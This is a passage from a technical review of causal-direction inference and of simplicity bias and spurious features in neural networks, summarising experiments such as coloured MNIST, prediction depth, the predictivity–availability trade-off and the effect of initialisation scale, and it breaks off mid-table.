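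The method computes the same sum for Y → X and chooses the direction with the smaller total. Marx and Vreeken connect this rule to the postulate. If the models are the true distributions, the expected number of bits for the data is the same in both directions, so only the lengths of the models can differ. This difference does not grow with the number of observations, unlike the number of bits needed to encode a predictor's mistakes.

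Each conditional model must also be described without using data on the variable it conditions on. Otherwise, observations of Y could shorten the description of P(X|Y), which would remove some of the repetition that can be used to identify the backward direction.

Bayesian model selection makes a similar comparison. A flexible model can usually fit the data equally well in either causal direction, so Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2024), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, compare the probability of the data averaged over all the settings that a prior allows, rather than the best fit. The prior for each direction encodes independent mechanisms by treating P(cause) and P(effect | cause) as unrelated. On 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each, drawn from their own models, the estimated error rate was about zero.

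Real data are harder. The usual test is the Tübingen benchmark, a collection of real pairs of variables with known causal directions. Dhir and colleagues' method had an AUC of 78.3% (50% is chance), compared with 63.9% for a method that assumes additive noise and 31.1% for one that assumes linear relations with non-Gaussian noise. The last score is well below chance, so a poorly chosen model class can do worse than guessing.

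*Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2026) examines four compression-type methods on the same benchmark. SLOPE, for example, fits regression curves in both directions and counts the bits needed to describe the curves and the remaining errors. The paper also scores each method using only its estimate of L(X) − L(Y), the description length of X alone minus that of Y alone.

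| Method | AUC of the full method (%) | AUC using L(X) − L(Y) alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | 80.5 | 53.7 |
| COMIC | 76.0 | 55.6 |
| bQCD | 71.1 | 54.7 |
| GPI | 68.1 | 49.0 |

The full methods do clearly better than guessing, but the results in the right-hand column are close to chance. Brogueira and Figueiredo attribute this to the methods' crude assumptions about the cause, such as that its distribution is uniform or Gaussian. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) presents another method, which assigns both variables the same length, so this part of the comparison cancels out. In effect, all these methods compare how easy each variable is to encode given the other. Their success is some evidence for an asymmetry between cause and effect, but it barely tests the full inequality, which also includes the length of each variable on its own. Brogueira and Figueiredo's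 own method estimates the length of the cause more carefully, and they report competitive results on the same pairs.

### Where the postulate fails

For some distributions, the two directions give equally short descriptions. If the cause and the noise are Gaussian and the relation is linear, a linear model with independent Gaussian noise also exists in the backward direction. Janzing and Steudel show that knowing P(X|Y) then does not shorten the description of P(Y), which still takes two numbers, a mean and a standard deviation. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026), which proposes to infer causal direction from how fast a model trains, states that the true causal factorization is always shorter. That claim is too strong, even if one accepts the postulate.

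A hidden common cause can make the descriptions in both causal directions too long. Suppose a hidden random string of n bits fixes the distributions of both X and Y through the same simple mechanism. Describing X and Y without the string takes about 2n bits in either direction, while a model that includes the string takes about n because the string is described only once. Janzing and Schölkopf treat such a case as a reason to reject both directions and look for a hidden cause, a biased selection of data or a causal loop. This is sensible, but it makes the postulate hard to refute, since any violation can be attributed to something unobserved.

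The mechanisms may also depend on each other because someone adjusted one to suit the other. If doctors choose doses knowing how patients respond to a drug, the distribution of doses contains information about the drug's effect, although the dose is still the cause. Janzing and Schölkopf would add the doctors' knowledge to the model as a further causal link. But a researcher who has only the doses and the outcomes cannot do this, and may infer the wrong causal direction.

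A more basic difficulty is that even a simple system can have a distribution of infinite complexity. A coin, for example, might land heads with a probability that no program can compute. Janzing and Schölkopf suggest describing probabilities only to a certain accuracy. The comparison between the two directions then depends on the chosen accuracy and on whether there are enough data to support that accuracy.

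### Describing everything and predicting one label

Even where the postulate holds, it does not imply that simplicity bias leads to a causal predictor. The inequality compares two complete descriptions of the same joint distribution. Standard training only requires a classifier to predict the label, not to describe the inputs.

Suppose a patient's risk factors affect whether the patient has pneumonia, and pneumonia affects which department takes the scan. One department places a metal token in its scans. The causal model uses 300 bits to describe the distribution of risk factors, 400 for how they lead to pneumonia, and 20 for how often the token appears with and without pneumonia. Suppose these 720 bits are the shortest description of the joint distribution, as the postulate requires. The rule that predicts pneumonia from the token also needs only two probabilities, or 20 bits. A learner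 that has to predict pneumonia therefore chooses between a 400-bit rule and a 20-bit one, and the length of the full causal model doesn't affect its choice. If predicting from the risk factors instead of the token saves 0.1 bits per patient, the formula for N_min implies that the learner switches to the longer rule at 3,800 patients.

Even a learner that had the whole causal model would use the token. Whenever the risk factors leave some doubt, the token adds information, so the best prediction for patients at this hospital uses both. Ignoring the token makes sense only for someone who expects other hospitals to place tokens differently. The causal model shows which mechanisms could change separately, but not which will. How well predictors restricted to causes perform on real tabular data has to be tested separately.

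In many recognition tasks, the label causes the input. Someone who intends to write a seven produces an image of a seven, and a disease produces the signs on a scan. One of Janzing and Schölkopf's examples fits this pattern. A binary variable X, read here as the label, takes the values −1 and 1 equally often. The input Y has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on μ − λ for one label and on μ + λ for the other. In the causal direction, describing the joint distribution requires three numbers: μ, λ and σ. In the backward direction, P(Y) requires all three, and P(X|Y), an S-shaped curve, requires two more, μ and λ/σ². The causal description is shorter, as the postulate predicts.

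But the classifier needs only P(Y|X), which takes two numbers, while the causal mechanism P(X|Y) takes three. The shortest predictor therefore follows the non-causal direction, and the correct rule in that direction can change even when the causal mechanism does not. In the original data, where the labels are balanced, an input exactly halfway between the two centres is equally likely to have either label. If nine in ten labels are positive after a shift, the odds that the same input is positive become nine to one, although each label still produces the same kinds of input. A rule learned from the balanced data would still give it even odds.

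### Adapting after a shift

A causal model might also have an advantage once a learner receives some data from the new distribution. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) propose in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* that the correct causal model adapts faster because a typical change affects only one or a few mechanisms. For instance, suppose rain causes people to open umbrellas, and it starts to rain more often. A model that describes how often it rains, and then how rain affects umbrella use, only has to update the first part. The reverse model has to update both how often umbrellas are open and what an open umbrella implies about rain.

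In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, both variables had ten possible values. The causal model and the reverse model each need 9 free probabilities for their first variable and 90 for the second given the first, 99 in all. Without a shift, both predict new data equally well. When the distribution of the cause changes, the causal model has to re-estimate only 9 probabilities, while the reverse model has to re-estimate all 99. Bengio and colleagues trained both models on each of 100 distributions, then changed the distribution of the cause in 100 ways for each. The causal model typically adapted faster, with the largest difference in the first 10 to 20 new examples. With enough new data, both models performed equally well.

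This count of parameters does not fully explain the speed. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* that standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent do not usually depend on how many parameters need updating. In the bounds they use, the two models differ mainly in the squared distance between the old parameters and the best new ones. For variables with m possible values, they prove that when the cause changes, this squared distance is at least m times as large for the reverse model as for the causal model. This supports the original claim for the kind of shift that Bengio and colleagues tested.

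The result can reverse if the shift changes the effect instead of the cause. Le Priol and colleagues studied interventions that set the effect at random, independently of its cause. The causal model then has to change its whole table of effects given causes, and it starts closer to its new optimum than the reverse model does only if the effect's new distribution falls within a certain region. They simulated variables with 20 values, using 100 pairs of original and shifted distributions for each setting. When they drew the original mechanisms uniformly, the reverse model adapted faster after interventions on the effect. Its lead was smaller than the causal model's lead after interventions on the cause, so the causal model was still faster when both kinds of intervention were weighted equally.

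Uniform sampling also tends to make the effect more evenly distributed than the cause, which alone reveals the causal direction. When Le Priol and colleagues removed this clue by drawing sparser mechanisms, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) likewise found that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other modular models, though the causal models mostly confined their updates to the modules that had changed.

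Fast adaptation also differs from the usual test of OOD generalization, in which the learner gets no examples from the new distribution. In Le Priol and colleagues' setup, both models start with a perfect fit to the original distribution, so they make the same predictions and are equally wrong about the shifted data until the first new example arrives.

### Compressing data from several environments

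Data from several environments can already make a difference during training. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025) studies how to compress such data when the environments share most of their mechanisms. One of its examples is data on physical health and sleep quality from different countries. A mechanism that is the same in every country needs to be described only once, and each country's description can refer back to it.

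Suppose health and sleep each have ten levels, and health affects sleep in the same way in ten countries that differ in how healthy people are. With data from only one country, however much, the probability tables take 99 numbers in either direction, so counting table entries can't distinguish the two. With data from all ten countries, the causal direction takes 9 numbers per country for the distribution of health and 90 for a single shared table of how sleep depends on health, or 180 in total. The backward direction takes 990, because the distribution of sleep and the table of how health depends on sleep generally both differ between countries.

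Wendong and colleagues prove that, under some coding schemes, the shortest description uses causal factorizations and assumes the fewest changes of mechanism. In their framework, causal direction is a property of the program that compression selects, and it depends on which class of programs is allowed. They do not claim to recover the true causal graph. They hypothesize that language models might acquire causal knowledge this way.

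The same reasoning applies to the metal token. If every hospital places tokens according to its own rule, predicting pneumonia from the token takes 20 bits per hospital, whereas the 400-bit rule based on risk factors needs to be stated only once. The two take equally many bits at 20 hospitals, and with more hospitals the risk-factor rule is shorter, even before counting its better predictions. This saving depends on describing each hospital separately. Standard training usually pools the examples without marking which hospital they came from, so the learner can use one 20-bit token rule for all of them. The only penalty for relying on the token is then the errors this rule makes when hospitals place tokens differently.

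## Experiments that vary which feature is simple

In most of the examples so far, the spurious feature has been simpler than the core feature. In the hospital example, the spurious rule took 20 bits and the core rule took 400. An experimenter can reverse this in an artificial dataset. If failures after a shift depend on which feature is simpler, a network that fails when the spurious feature is simpler should do well when the core feature is simpler.

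### Swapping the label and the spurious feature

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) made this reversal by changing what the network had to predict. In their dataset of coloured MNIST digits, each digit has its own colour in nearly all the training images. Colour is the spurious feature when the network is trained to predict the digit, and the digit is the spurious feature when it is trained to predict the colour. Two other datasets pair CIFAR-10 objects with types of image corruption, each using a different set. The test images contain every combination equally often, so the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

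| Label | Spurious feature | Accuracy after training on paired data (%) | Accuracy after training on unpaired data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Digit | 99.97 | 100.00 |
| Digit | Colour | 50.34 | 96.41 |
| Corruption (first set) | Object | 98.34 | 99.62 |
| Object | Corruption (first set) | 22.72 | 80.00 |
| Corruption (second set) | Object | 98.64 | 99.80 |
| Object | Corruption (second set) | 21.07 | 79.65 |

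Nam and colleagues call a spurious feature malignant (later writers say harmful) if training with it lowers accuracy on the balanced test images, and benign if it does not. Colour was malignant for digit recognition, but digits were benign for colour recognition. Corruptions and objects showed the same pattern, with corruptions as the malignant feature. They attribute this to the network using whichever feature is easier to learn, so a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended one.

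The low accuracies in the table may also have arisen because the spurious features were more accurate, not just easier to learn. In these training sets, 99% of the images follow the usual pairing, so colour alone predicts 99% of the digit labels, while a network that learned from unpaired images got only 96.41% right. A version with 95% pairing gives better evidence of simplicity bias, because colour is then slightly less accurate than the digit's shape. Accuracy on the balanced images still fell to 77.63%. The photographs do not allow this comparison, since a network recognizes only about 80% of the objects even without a spurious feature, and the corruption always predicts more than 80% of the labels.

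The benign features also hurt accuracy somewhat. When objects were the spurious feature in the first set, the error rate for naming the corruption more than quadrupled, from 0.38% to 1.66%.

Nam and colleagues did not separately measure how easy each feature was, and inferred it mostly from which feature did harm when it was spurious. The loss curves from training gave some further evidence. When colour was the spurious feature, the loss on images with the usual pairing quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later. When the digit was the spurious feature, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. But these curves come from the same training runs that showed the harm, so Nam and colleagues could not have used them to predict it.

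### Prediction depth

In *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), Murali, Puli and colleagues state that spurious features hurt generalization only when they are easier to learn than the core features. They measure how easy a feature is to learn by prediction depth, which Baldock and colleagues introduced in 2021. Prediction depth is the number of layers a trained network needs before its answer for a given image settles.

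1. Run a sample of the training images through the network and record the output of every layer.
2. Run the image of interest through the network too. At each layer, find the 29 recorded images with the most similar outputs, and count the majority label among them as that layer's vote.
3. Find the earliest layer whose vote agrees with the votes of all later layers. The position of this layer is the prediction depth.

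If the predictions at a network's six layers are "cow", "no cow", "cow", "cow", "cow", "cow", the prediction depth is 3. If the neighbours are almost evenly split in any of the last three layers, the depth is undefined. The average depth over many images measures how difficult a dataset is for that network.

Murali and colleagues applied this measure to KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes. A network trained on the plain characters had a mean depth of 5.25 and classified about 98% of test images correctly. They then added a white patch whose position indicated the class. A network trained on these images had a mean depth of 1.06, and its accuracy on the plain characters was about 8%, no better than guessing.

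For the main test of the rule, the researchers made each image by placing one small picture above another. Each half showed one of two classes, and either half alone predicted the label perfectly in training. The top half was the spurious feature, and the researchers blanked it out at test time. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Spurious picture (mean depth) | Core picture (mean depth) | Accuracy with the spurious picture blanked (%) |
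|---|---|---|
| Photograph (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95 ± 0.30 |
| Digit (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75 ± 2.96 |
| Photograph (6.8) | Japanese character (5) | 98.30 ± 1.08 |
| Digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5) | 50.48 ± 2.64 |
| Photograph (6.8) | Digit (2.2) | 99.5 ± 0.66 |
| Japanese character with patch (1.1) | Digit (2.2) | 68.78 ± 20.03 |

Shah and colleagues had concluded from similar images that simplicity bias is a pitfall. Here the same bias protected the network whenever the spurious picture was a photograph, because the network made almost no use of the photographs even though they predicted the label perfectly.

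The last row is an exception. The patch is easier than the digit, so the rule predicts an accuracy near 50%, but accuracy averaged almost 69% over four runs and varied widely between them. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the small difference in depth, only 1.1 layers, and report that networks with different random starting values came to rely on different features. With a difference of 1.7 layers, between digits and clothing, accuracy fell to chance. The rule therefore makes a firm prediction only when one feature is clearly easier. The depths in the table also match those published for a different network trained on all ten classes, so they may not be exact for this test's network and two-class tasks.

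The rule is also less informative than it sounds because of how Murali and colleagues define harm. They call a spurious feature harmful to a model if breaking its link with the label makes the label harder for that model to predict. A harmful feature is therefore one that made the task easier, regardless of its effect on accuracy. The substantive finding is that prediction depth, measured separately for each picture, forecast test accuracy for five of the six pairs.

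The definition refers to a particular model because a feature can be harmful to one network and benign for another. Suppose a network is trained to classify digits as even or odd, and the training images have a white patch at the bottom left of even digits and at the bottom right of odd ones. A fully connected network learns to use the patch's position and fails when the patch is placed at random. Murali and colleagues compare it with a network that processes small pieces of the image separately and combines the results without regard to their position. This network cannot use the patch's position, so the patch does not affect it.

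### Predictivity and availability

In the domino images, both features predicted every label, but an easy feature can also be less reliable than a difficult one. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) studies this case by training a five-layer network on lists of 32 binary numbers. The first 16 numbers contain an easy feature, which a linear rule can extract, and the other 16 contain a difficult feature, which requires a nonlinear computation. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did.

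The network used the difficult feature when the easy one was only weakly predictive. As the easy feature became more reliable, the network switched to it before the two were equally reliable. When the easy feature matched 80% of the labels, the network already relied more on it than on the difficult one. The training set had only 256 examples, and compression theory predicts that the switching point would move with more data.

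Hermann and Lampinen also found a way to estimate, before training, how easy a feature is to learn. They fitted linear classifiers to the activations of untrained image networks and found that colour was easiest to read out, followed by shape and then texture. When they trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Unlike the loss curves of Nam and colleagues, this measurement does not depend on the outcome it is meant to explain.

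In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call the two quantities predictivity and availability. Predictivity is the probability that a feature indicates the correct training label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. In their synthetic data, each feature is a single number, which the researchers multiply by a scaling factor and spread over 100 inputs. A larger factor makes the feature more available without changing its predictivity. They can also make a feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network.

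When two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier may use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore computed how much more a network's answers followed the spurious feature than the core feature, subtracted the same quantity for the best classifier, and called the difference the shortcut bias. Networks preferred the more available feature when both had a predictivity of 0.9, and with a large enough scaling factor they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The shortcut bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear networks.

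In these scaling experiments, the two features were equally simple in the sense used by Shah and colleagues, because a single threshold on either one separates the classes equally well. The spurious feature was only larger. Size also mattered in images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, where a standard image classifier relied on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. So a feature can be easier for a network to learn without being a simpler function, and the claim that a spurious feature is harmful only if it is simpler is false if "simpler" refers to the complexity of the decision boundary.

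Hermann and colleagues also derived how predictivity and availability trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer of nonlinear (ReLU) units. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's scaling factor and μ is the distance of each class average from zero in standard deviations, which increases with predictivity. A core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 has a μ of about 1.28. If a spurious feature has twice the scaling factor, the network is more sensitive to it whenever its μ is above 0.64, which corresponds to a predictivity of about 0.74. Under the same analysis, linear networks do not favor the more available feature.

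The derivation shows the direction of the preference but gives little information about its size. It replaces the exact formula for the network with a quadratic approximation. It also assumes that features vary very little within each class, which is a poor assumption for a feature that gives the wrong label 10% of the time.

The trade-off also appears in more natural images. In Waterbirds, a dataset for classifying birds by type, the background partly predicts the type. Hermann and colleagues varied how predictive the background was and found that networks relied on it more than the best classifier would. They then made the background less available by enlarging the bird or by removing parts of the background or its colour. These changes improved accuracy on images whose background suggested the wrong type of bird.

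Outside synthetic data, it is harder to separate a feature's availability from how well it predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a spurious feature rose with its correlation with the label. A high availability score can therefore mean that a feature is easy to extract, that it predicts the label well, or both.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, combine the two in a condition for the start of training. Let βs and βc be the strengths of the spurious and core features, and let α be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The network learns the spurious feature first if

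βs × (2α − 1) > βc

To be learned first, a spurious feature that agrees with 95% of the labels needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature, while one that agrees with 60% must be more than five times as strong. Fazla and Hashemi prove this for a simplified model of very wide networks, and only for an initial period of training, so a network that starts with the spurious feature may still learn the core feature later.

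### Slower learning of the core feature

Final accuracy can hide delays in learning. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) measured how long a network takes to learn the core feature when a spurious one is present. Their inputs are lists of numbers that are each +1 or −1. In one version, each feature is a parity, which is the product of a chosen group of inputs and equals +1 if the group contains an even number of −1s. Parities of larger groups are much harder to learn, so the group size controls the difficulty. The core feature always equals the label, and the spurious feature matches the label with probability λ. The network received fresh examples throughout training.

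Models learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger. But a spurious feature about as complex as the core feature, or only slightly simpler, could also delay learning substantially, so spurious features can do harm even when they are not clearly easier to learn.

A short calculation explains the delay. Suppose one part of the network has already learned the best prediction from the spurious feature alone. It then gives the correct label a probability of λ when the spurious feature agrees with the label, and 1 − λ when it does not. The remaining errors, which drive further learning, are 1 − λ on a share λ of the examples and λ on a share 1 − λ, or 2λ(1 − λ) on average. In a network that has learned nothing, the average error is 1/2. The signal for learning the core feature is therefore weaker by a factor of

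4λ(1 − λ)

The factor is 0.75 for λ = 0.75, 0.36 for λ = 0.9 and about 0.04 for λ = 0.99. At λ = 1 it is zero, because the network has no errors left from which to learn the core feature. This fits the domino images, where the spurious picture predicted every label and accuracy fell to chance. The formula does not include the spurious feature's complexity, but complexity affects the timing, since an easier feature weakens the signal sooner.

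Qiu and colleagues also compared the two learning signals at the start of training. The signal for a parity falls exponentially with the size of its group, whereas imperfect correlation only multiplies the spurious signal by 2λ − 1, the same factor as in Fazla and Hashemi's condition. At least for parities, a slightly simpler feature can therefore have the stronger signal even when it is much less predictive.

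With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when λ was 0.99. But with a limited dataset, slower learning led to worse performance. So whether the same spurious feature is harmful can depend on how much data the network has and when training stops.

A network can also learn the spurious and core features at the same time. This happened when Qiu and colleagues used staircase functions as the features. These functions add up products of one input, two inputs, three inputs and so on, and learning the shorter products helps a network learn the longer ones. Their learning curves are also more like those of real datasets.

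### When a weak correlation helped

O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, found a benefit from a spurious correlation. They trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In part of the training data, squares were always on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the rest, position was unrelated to shape. They varied the size of the biased part, starting from zero, and tested each network on images in which position was also unrelated to shape.

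When the biased part made up 10% to 50% of the training data, the networks did better on the unbiased test than networks trained without any bias. With larger proportions, accuracy fell towards chance. At 40%, position matched the shape in about 60% of all training images. The network's internal representation carried some information about position, the spurious feature, even though the bias had not lowered its accuracy.

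O'Mahony and colleagues averaged the results over five random starts. They conjecture that the extra signal from position made the training problem easier to solve, but they did not test this. The improvement must have been fairly small, since the network could already classify new shapes easily after training on unbiased data. The result is weak evidence that spurious correlations help in general, but better evidence that difficulty alone does not determine whether a feature does harm, because position was the same feature throughout and only its predictivity changed.

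### Whether the rule holds

"Harmful only if simpler" is a tendency that holds well when both features are about equally predictive and one is clearly easier for the network in question, as in most of the domino pairs. It is not a reliable rule when the features differ enough in predictivity. Hermann and Lampinen's network relied on the difficult feature when the easy one was a poor guide to the label. If the difficult feature had broken after the shift, the harmful feature would have been the harder one. In the coloured-digit test, the harmful watermarks were in fact more complex than the digit.

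An easier spurious feature does not always do harm, either. An easy feature with little predictivity may have no effect on the final accuracy, and in O'Mahony and colleagues' experiment it coincided with an improvement. More accurately, a spurious feature tends to do harm when its combination of availability and predictivity exceeds that of the core feature. This rule is harder to apply because it requires measuring both quantities for the particular network and dataset.

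None of these designs can show how often each arrangement occurs outside the laboratory. Nam and colleagues swapped the label and the spurious feature, which by construction produced one harmful case and one benign case per dataset, so the even split in their table does not estimate how often each occurs in practice. The benchmarks commonly used to test remedies for spurious correlations do not provide an estimate either. Qiu and colleagues found that the spurious features in these benchmarks are much simpler than the core feature, but the benchmarks, like the famous failures, are a poor sample because a benign spurious feature causes no failure that anyone would notice.

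## Experiments that weaken or strengthen the bias

Murali and colleagues changed which picture was simple and kept the learner the same, whereas other researchers keep the data fixed and change how strongly the learner favours simple functions. Most measure only accuracy on new examples from the training distribution (in-distribution accuracy). The few who also measure OOD accuracy have found that the two can move in opposite directions.

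### Larger initial weights

Valle Pérez and colleagues showed that networks with random parameters favour simple functions, but they could hardly change the strength of this preference, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalize well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used networks with the tanh activation function, which squeezes each unit's input into the range from −1 to 1, and drew the initial weights from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Raising σ moves such a network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Random weights then produce complex functions more often.

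The networks had seven binary inputs and ten layers. Mingard and colleagues trained them on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, networks with σ = 8 made far more errors than networks with σ = 1. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit the training examples did no better than chance. The σ = 1 networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, whereas the σ = 8 networks typically learned a more complex one.

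The chaotic regime weakens the bias but does not remove it. Even at σ = 8, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. A random network is still unlikely to compute a simple function, because complex functions are so much more numerous. There are roughly 2^K functions with a complexity of K bits, so the probability of each function has to halve with every extra bit for all levels of complexity to be equally likely. If it falls a little more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity K together have a probability proportional to 2^K × 2^(−0.8K) = 2^(0.2K). A random network is then about a million times as likely to compute a 120-bit function as a 20-bit one, although any particular 20-bit function is still far more probable than any particular 120-bit one. At σ = 1, the bias almost exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions.

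Changing σ might also affect how well gradient descent works, which could also explain the errors. Mingard and colleagues tested this by predicting the results of training from untrained networks. A function that gives the wrong answer on a share ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples only about 0.1% of the time. The researchers multiplied this probability by how often untrained networks produce functions of each complexity. The resulting prediction closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, at both values of σ. The preference that exists before training therefore seems to account for most of the difference.

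They also imposed a limit on complexity and discarded every trained network whose function exceeded it. If the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. Errors were lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising it further steadily increased the errors of the learner without a bias, but made little difference to the σ = 1 networks, whose bias acted as a complexity limit without anyone having to know the right limit in advance.

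In an earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues report similar results for images. With 1,000 training images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10, test errors increased as σ rose. When they corrupted some of the MNIST labels to make the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank.

All of these tests were in-distribution. They are strong evidence that weakening the bias harms ordinary generalization when the target is simple, but they do not show what happens after a distribution shift. Mingard and colleagues report that they could not make the bias much stronger than it is in ordinary networks, so their results cannot show whether a much stronger bias would help.

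### The parts of a network that produce the bias

Unlike in the tanh networks, raising σ barely changed the bias in networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) examined untrained networks to find out which parts of an architecture affect the bias. They report that the preference for simple functions depends on components such as ReLUs, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalization (which rescales the values within a layer). Other combinations can produce a preference for any level of complexity. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, inherit the bias from the same components.

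These findings mean that simplicity bias is at least partly a design choice. They come from untrained networks, so they show how to change the bias but not which strength is best for a given task.

### Activation functions learned for a task

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, learned the activation function from data. They described it by the heights of about 50 points, usually spread between −5 and 5 and joined by straight lines. They trained a network while keeping the activation function fixed, measured its loss on held-out examples, and adjusted the heights to lower this loss. They then repeated this with new random weights and a new split of the data, so that the function would not suit only one network.

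The researchers measured the complexity of the trained networks by total variation, which adds up the sizes of all the rises and falls in a network's output along a straight line from one training example to another. An output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, while one that goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again has a total variation of 3. They averaged this over many pairs of examples. Total variation was not used to choose the activation function, so it can be used to check whether the networks that generalized better were also more complex.

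On four image classification datasets, the learned activation functions barely improved on ReLUs. Starting from a ReLU, the search ended at a smooth curve very similar to GeLU, which is already widely used. Starting from a flat line, it found wave-like functions that did about as well as ReLUs.

The results changed when the networks had to solve the same image tasks by regression. A network had to output the class number, which the researchers rounded to the nearest class, instead of choosing among ten classes. With regression, learned activation functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks had higher total variation. For classification, accuracy and total variation were not clearly related. The numbering of the classes may partly explain the difference. Clothing categories, unlike digits, have no natural order, so a network that outputs their numbers has to jump between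 arbitrary values.

Learned activation functions also clearly helped on tabular data. Neural networks often do worse on such data than decision trees, which split the examples by thresholds on one column at a time. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer, and smooth functions represent such jumps poorly. Across 16 classification datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Learning a separate function for each input column worked best and sometimes beat the trees. But the best level of complexity differed between datasets, and on some, simple functions did best and ReLUs did quite well.

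The largest differences came from 22 algorithmic tasks, such as addition modulo 27. A single activation function learned on all the tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs. This accuracy was measured on the same tasks used to learn the function, not on new ones. Functions each learned on a single task averaged 54.0% across all 22, which is better evidence that the benefit transfers. On addition modulo 27, the learned function also reached high accuracy about ten times sooner than ReLUs.

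Whether complexity explains this gain is less certain. The functions learned for these additions look like sine waves, and a repeating function suits arithmetic that repeats. Although the additions are complex by total variation, they are simple by Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can do them. Teney and colleagues warn that complexity is only one aspect of a learner's inductive bias. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, networks with ReLUs and networks with learned functions differed in accuracy even when they had the same total variation.

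All these results are in-distribution. The paper's only test under a distribution shift uses the MNIST-CIFAR images, here with ten classes. ReLU networks again used only the digit. Teney and colleagues learned one activation function using held-out images in which only the digit predicted the label, and another using images in which only the photograph did. Each function steered new networks towards the part of the image that had predicted the label when the function was learned.

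Changing the architecture redirected the bias, but only partly. Networks with the function chosen for photographs classified them less accurately than networks trained on data where only the photographs were informative. With enough further training, the networks using this function went back to relying mainly on the digit, so training had to stop early. The search also needed held-out images that already showed which half would stay predictive, so someone still had to decide which half the network should rely on.

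### Smoother image classifiers

Simple networks on small datasets may be a poor guide to modern image classifiers. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, therefore modified three CLIP models, which OpenAI had trained on images paired with text. They replaced the ReLUs in two of them, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, with a version that has a smoothing parameter β. At β = 1 it is an ordinary ReLU, and lower values round off its corner. The third, ViT-B/16, is a transformer without ReLUs, so they changed the scale of its layer normalization instead.

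The measure of simplicity bias is the model's sensitivity to coarse patterns (low frequencies) divided by its sensitivity to fine detail (high frequencies), and a higher ratio counts as a stronger bias. Images were separated into these two bands and a band between them. Sensitivity to a band is how much the model's class scores change, for a given amount of change in the image, as that band of another image is gradually added. For ResNet-50 after further training on CIFAR-10, the ratio rose from 1.59 at β = 1 to 2.39 at β = 0.7. Nearly all of the increase came from lower sensitivity to fine detail, which fell from 2.06 to 1.36, while sensitivity to coarse patterns stayed almost the same.

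A measure adapted from total variation did not change consistently, so whether smoothing strengthened the bias depends on how one measures simplicity. Chang and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test of making a classifier less sensitive to fine detail than of strengthening its simplicity bias.

They trained the models further on two tasks, CIFAR-10 and iWildCam, and tested them in and out of distribution. The OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which are newer and have the same ten classes but slightly different images. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and its OOD photographs come from cameras that are not in the training data. Its F1 scores combine the share of each species' animals that a model finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. The table compares each original model with one that has a stronger bias,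 using β = 0.7 for the ResNets on CIFAR, β = 0.9 on iWildCam, and a normalization scale of 0.9 for the transformer.

| Model | Test | In-distribution score (%), original → stronger bias | OOD score (%), original → stronger bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 96.01 → 96.69 | 90.20 → 92.30 |
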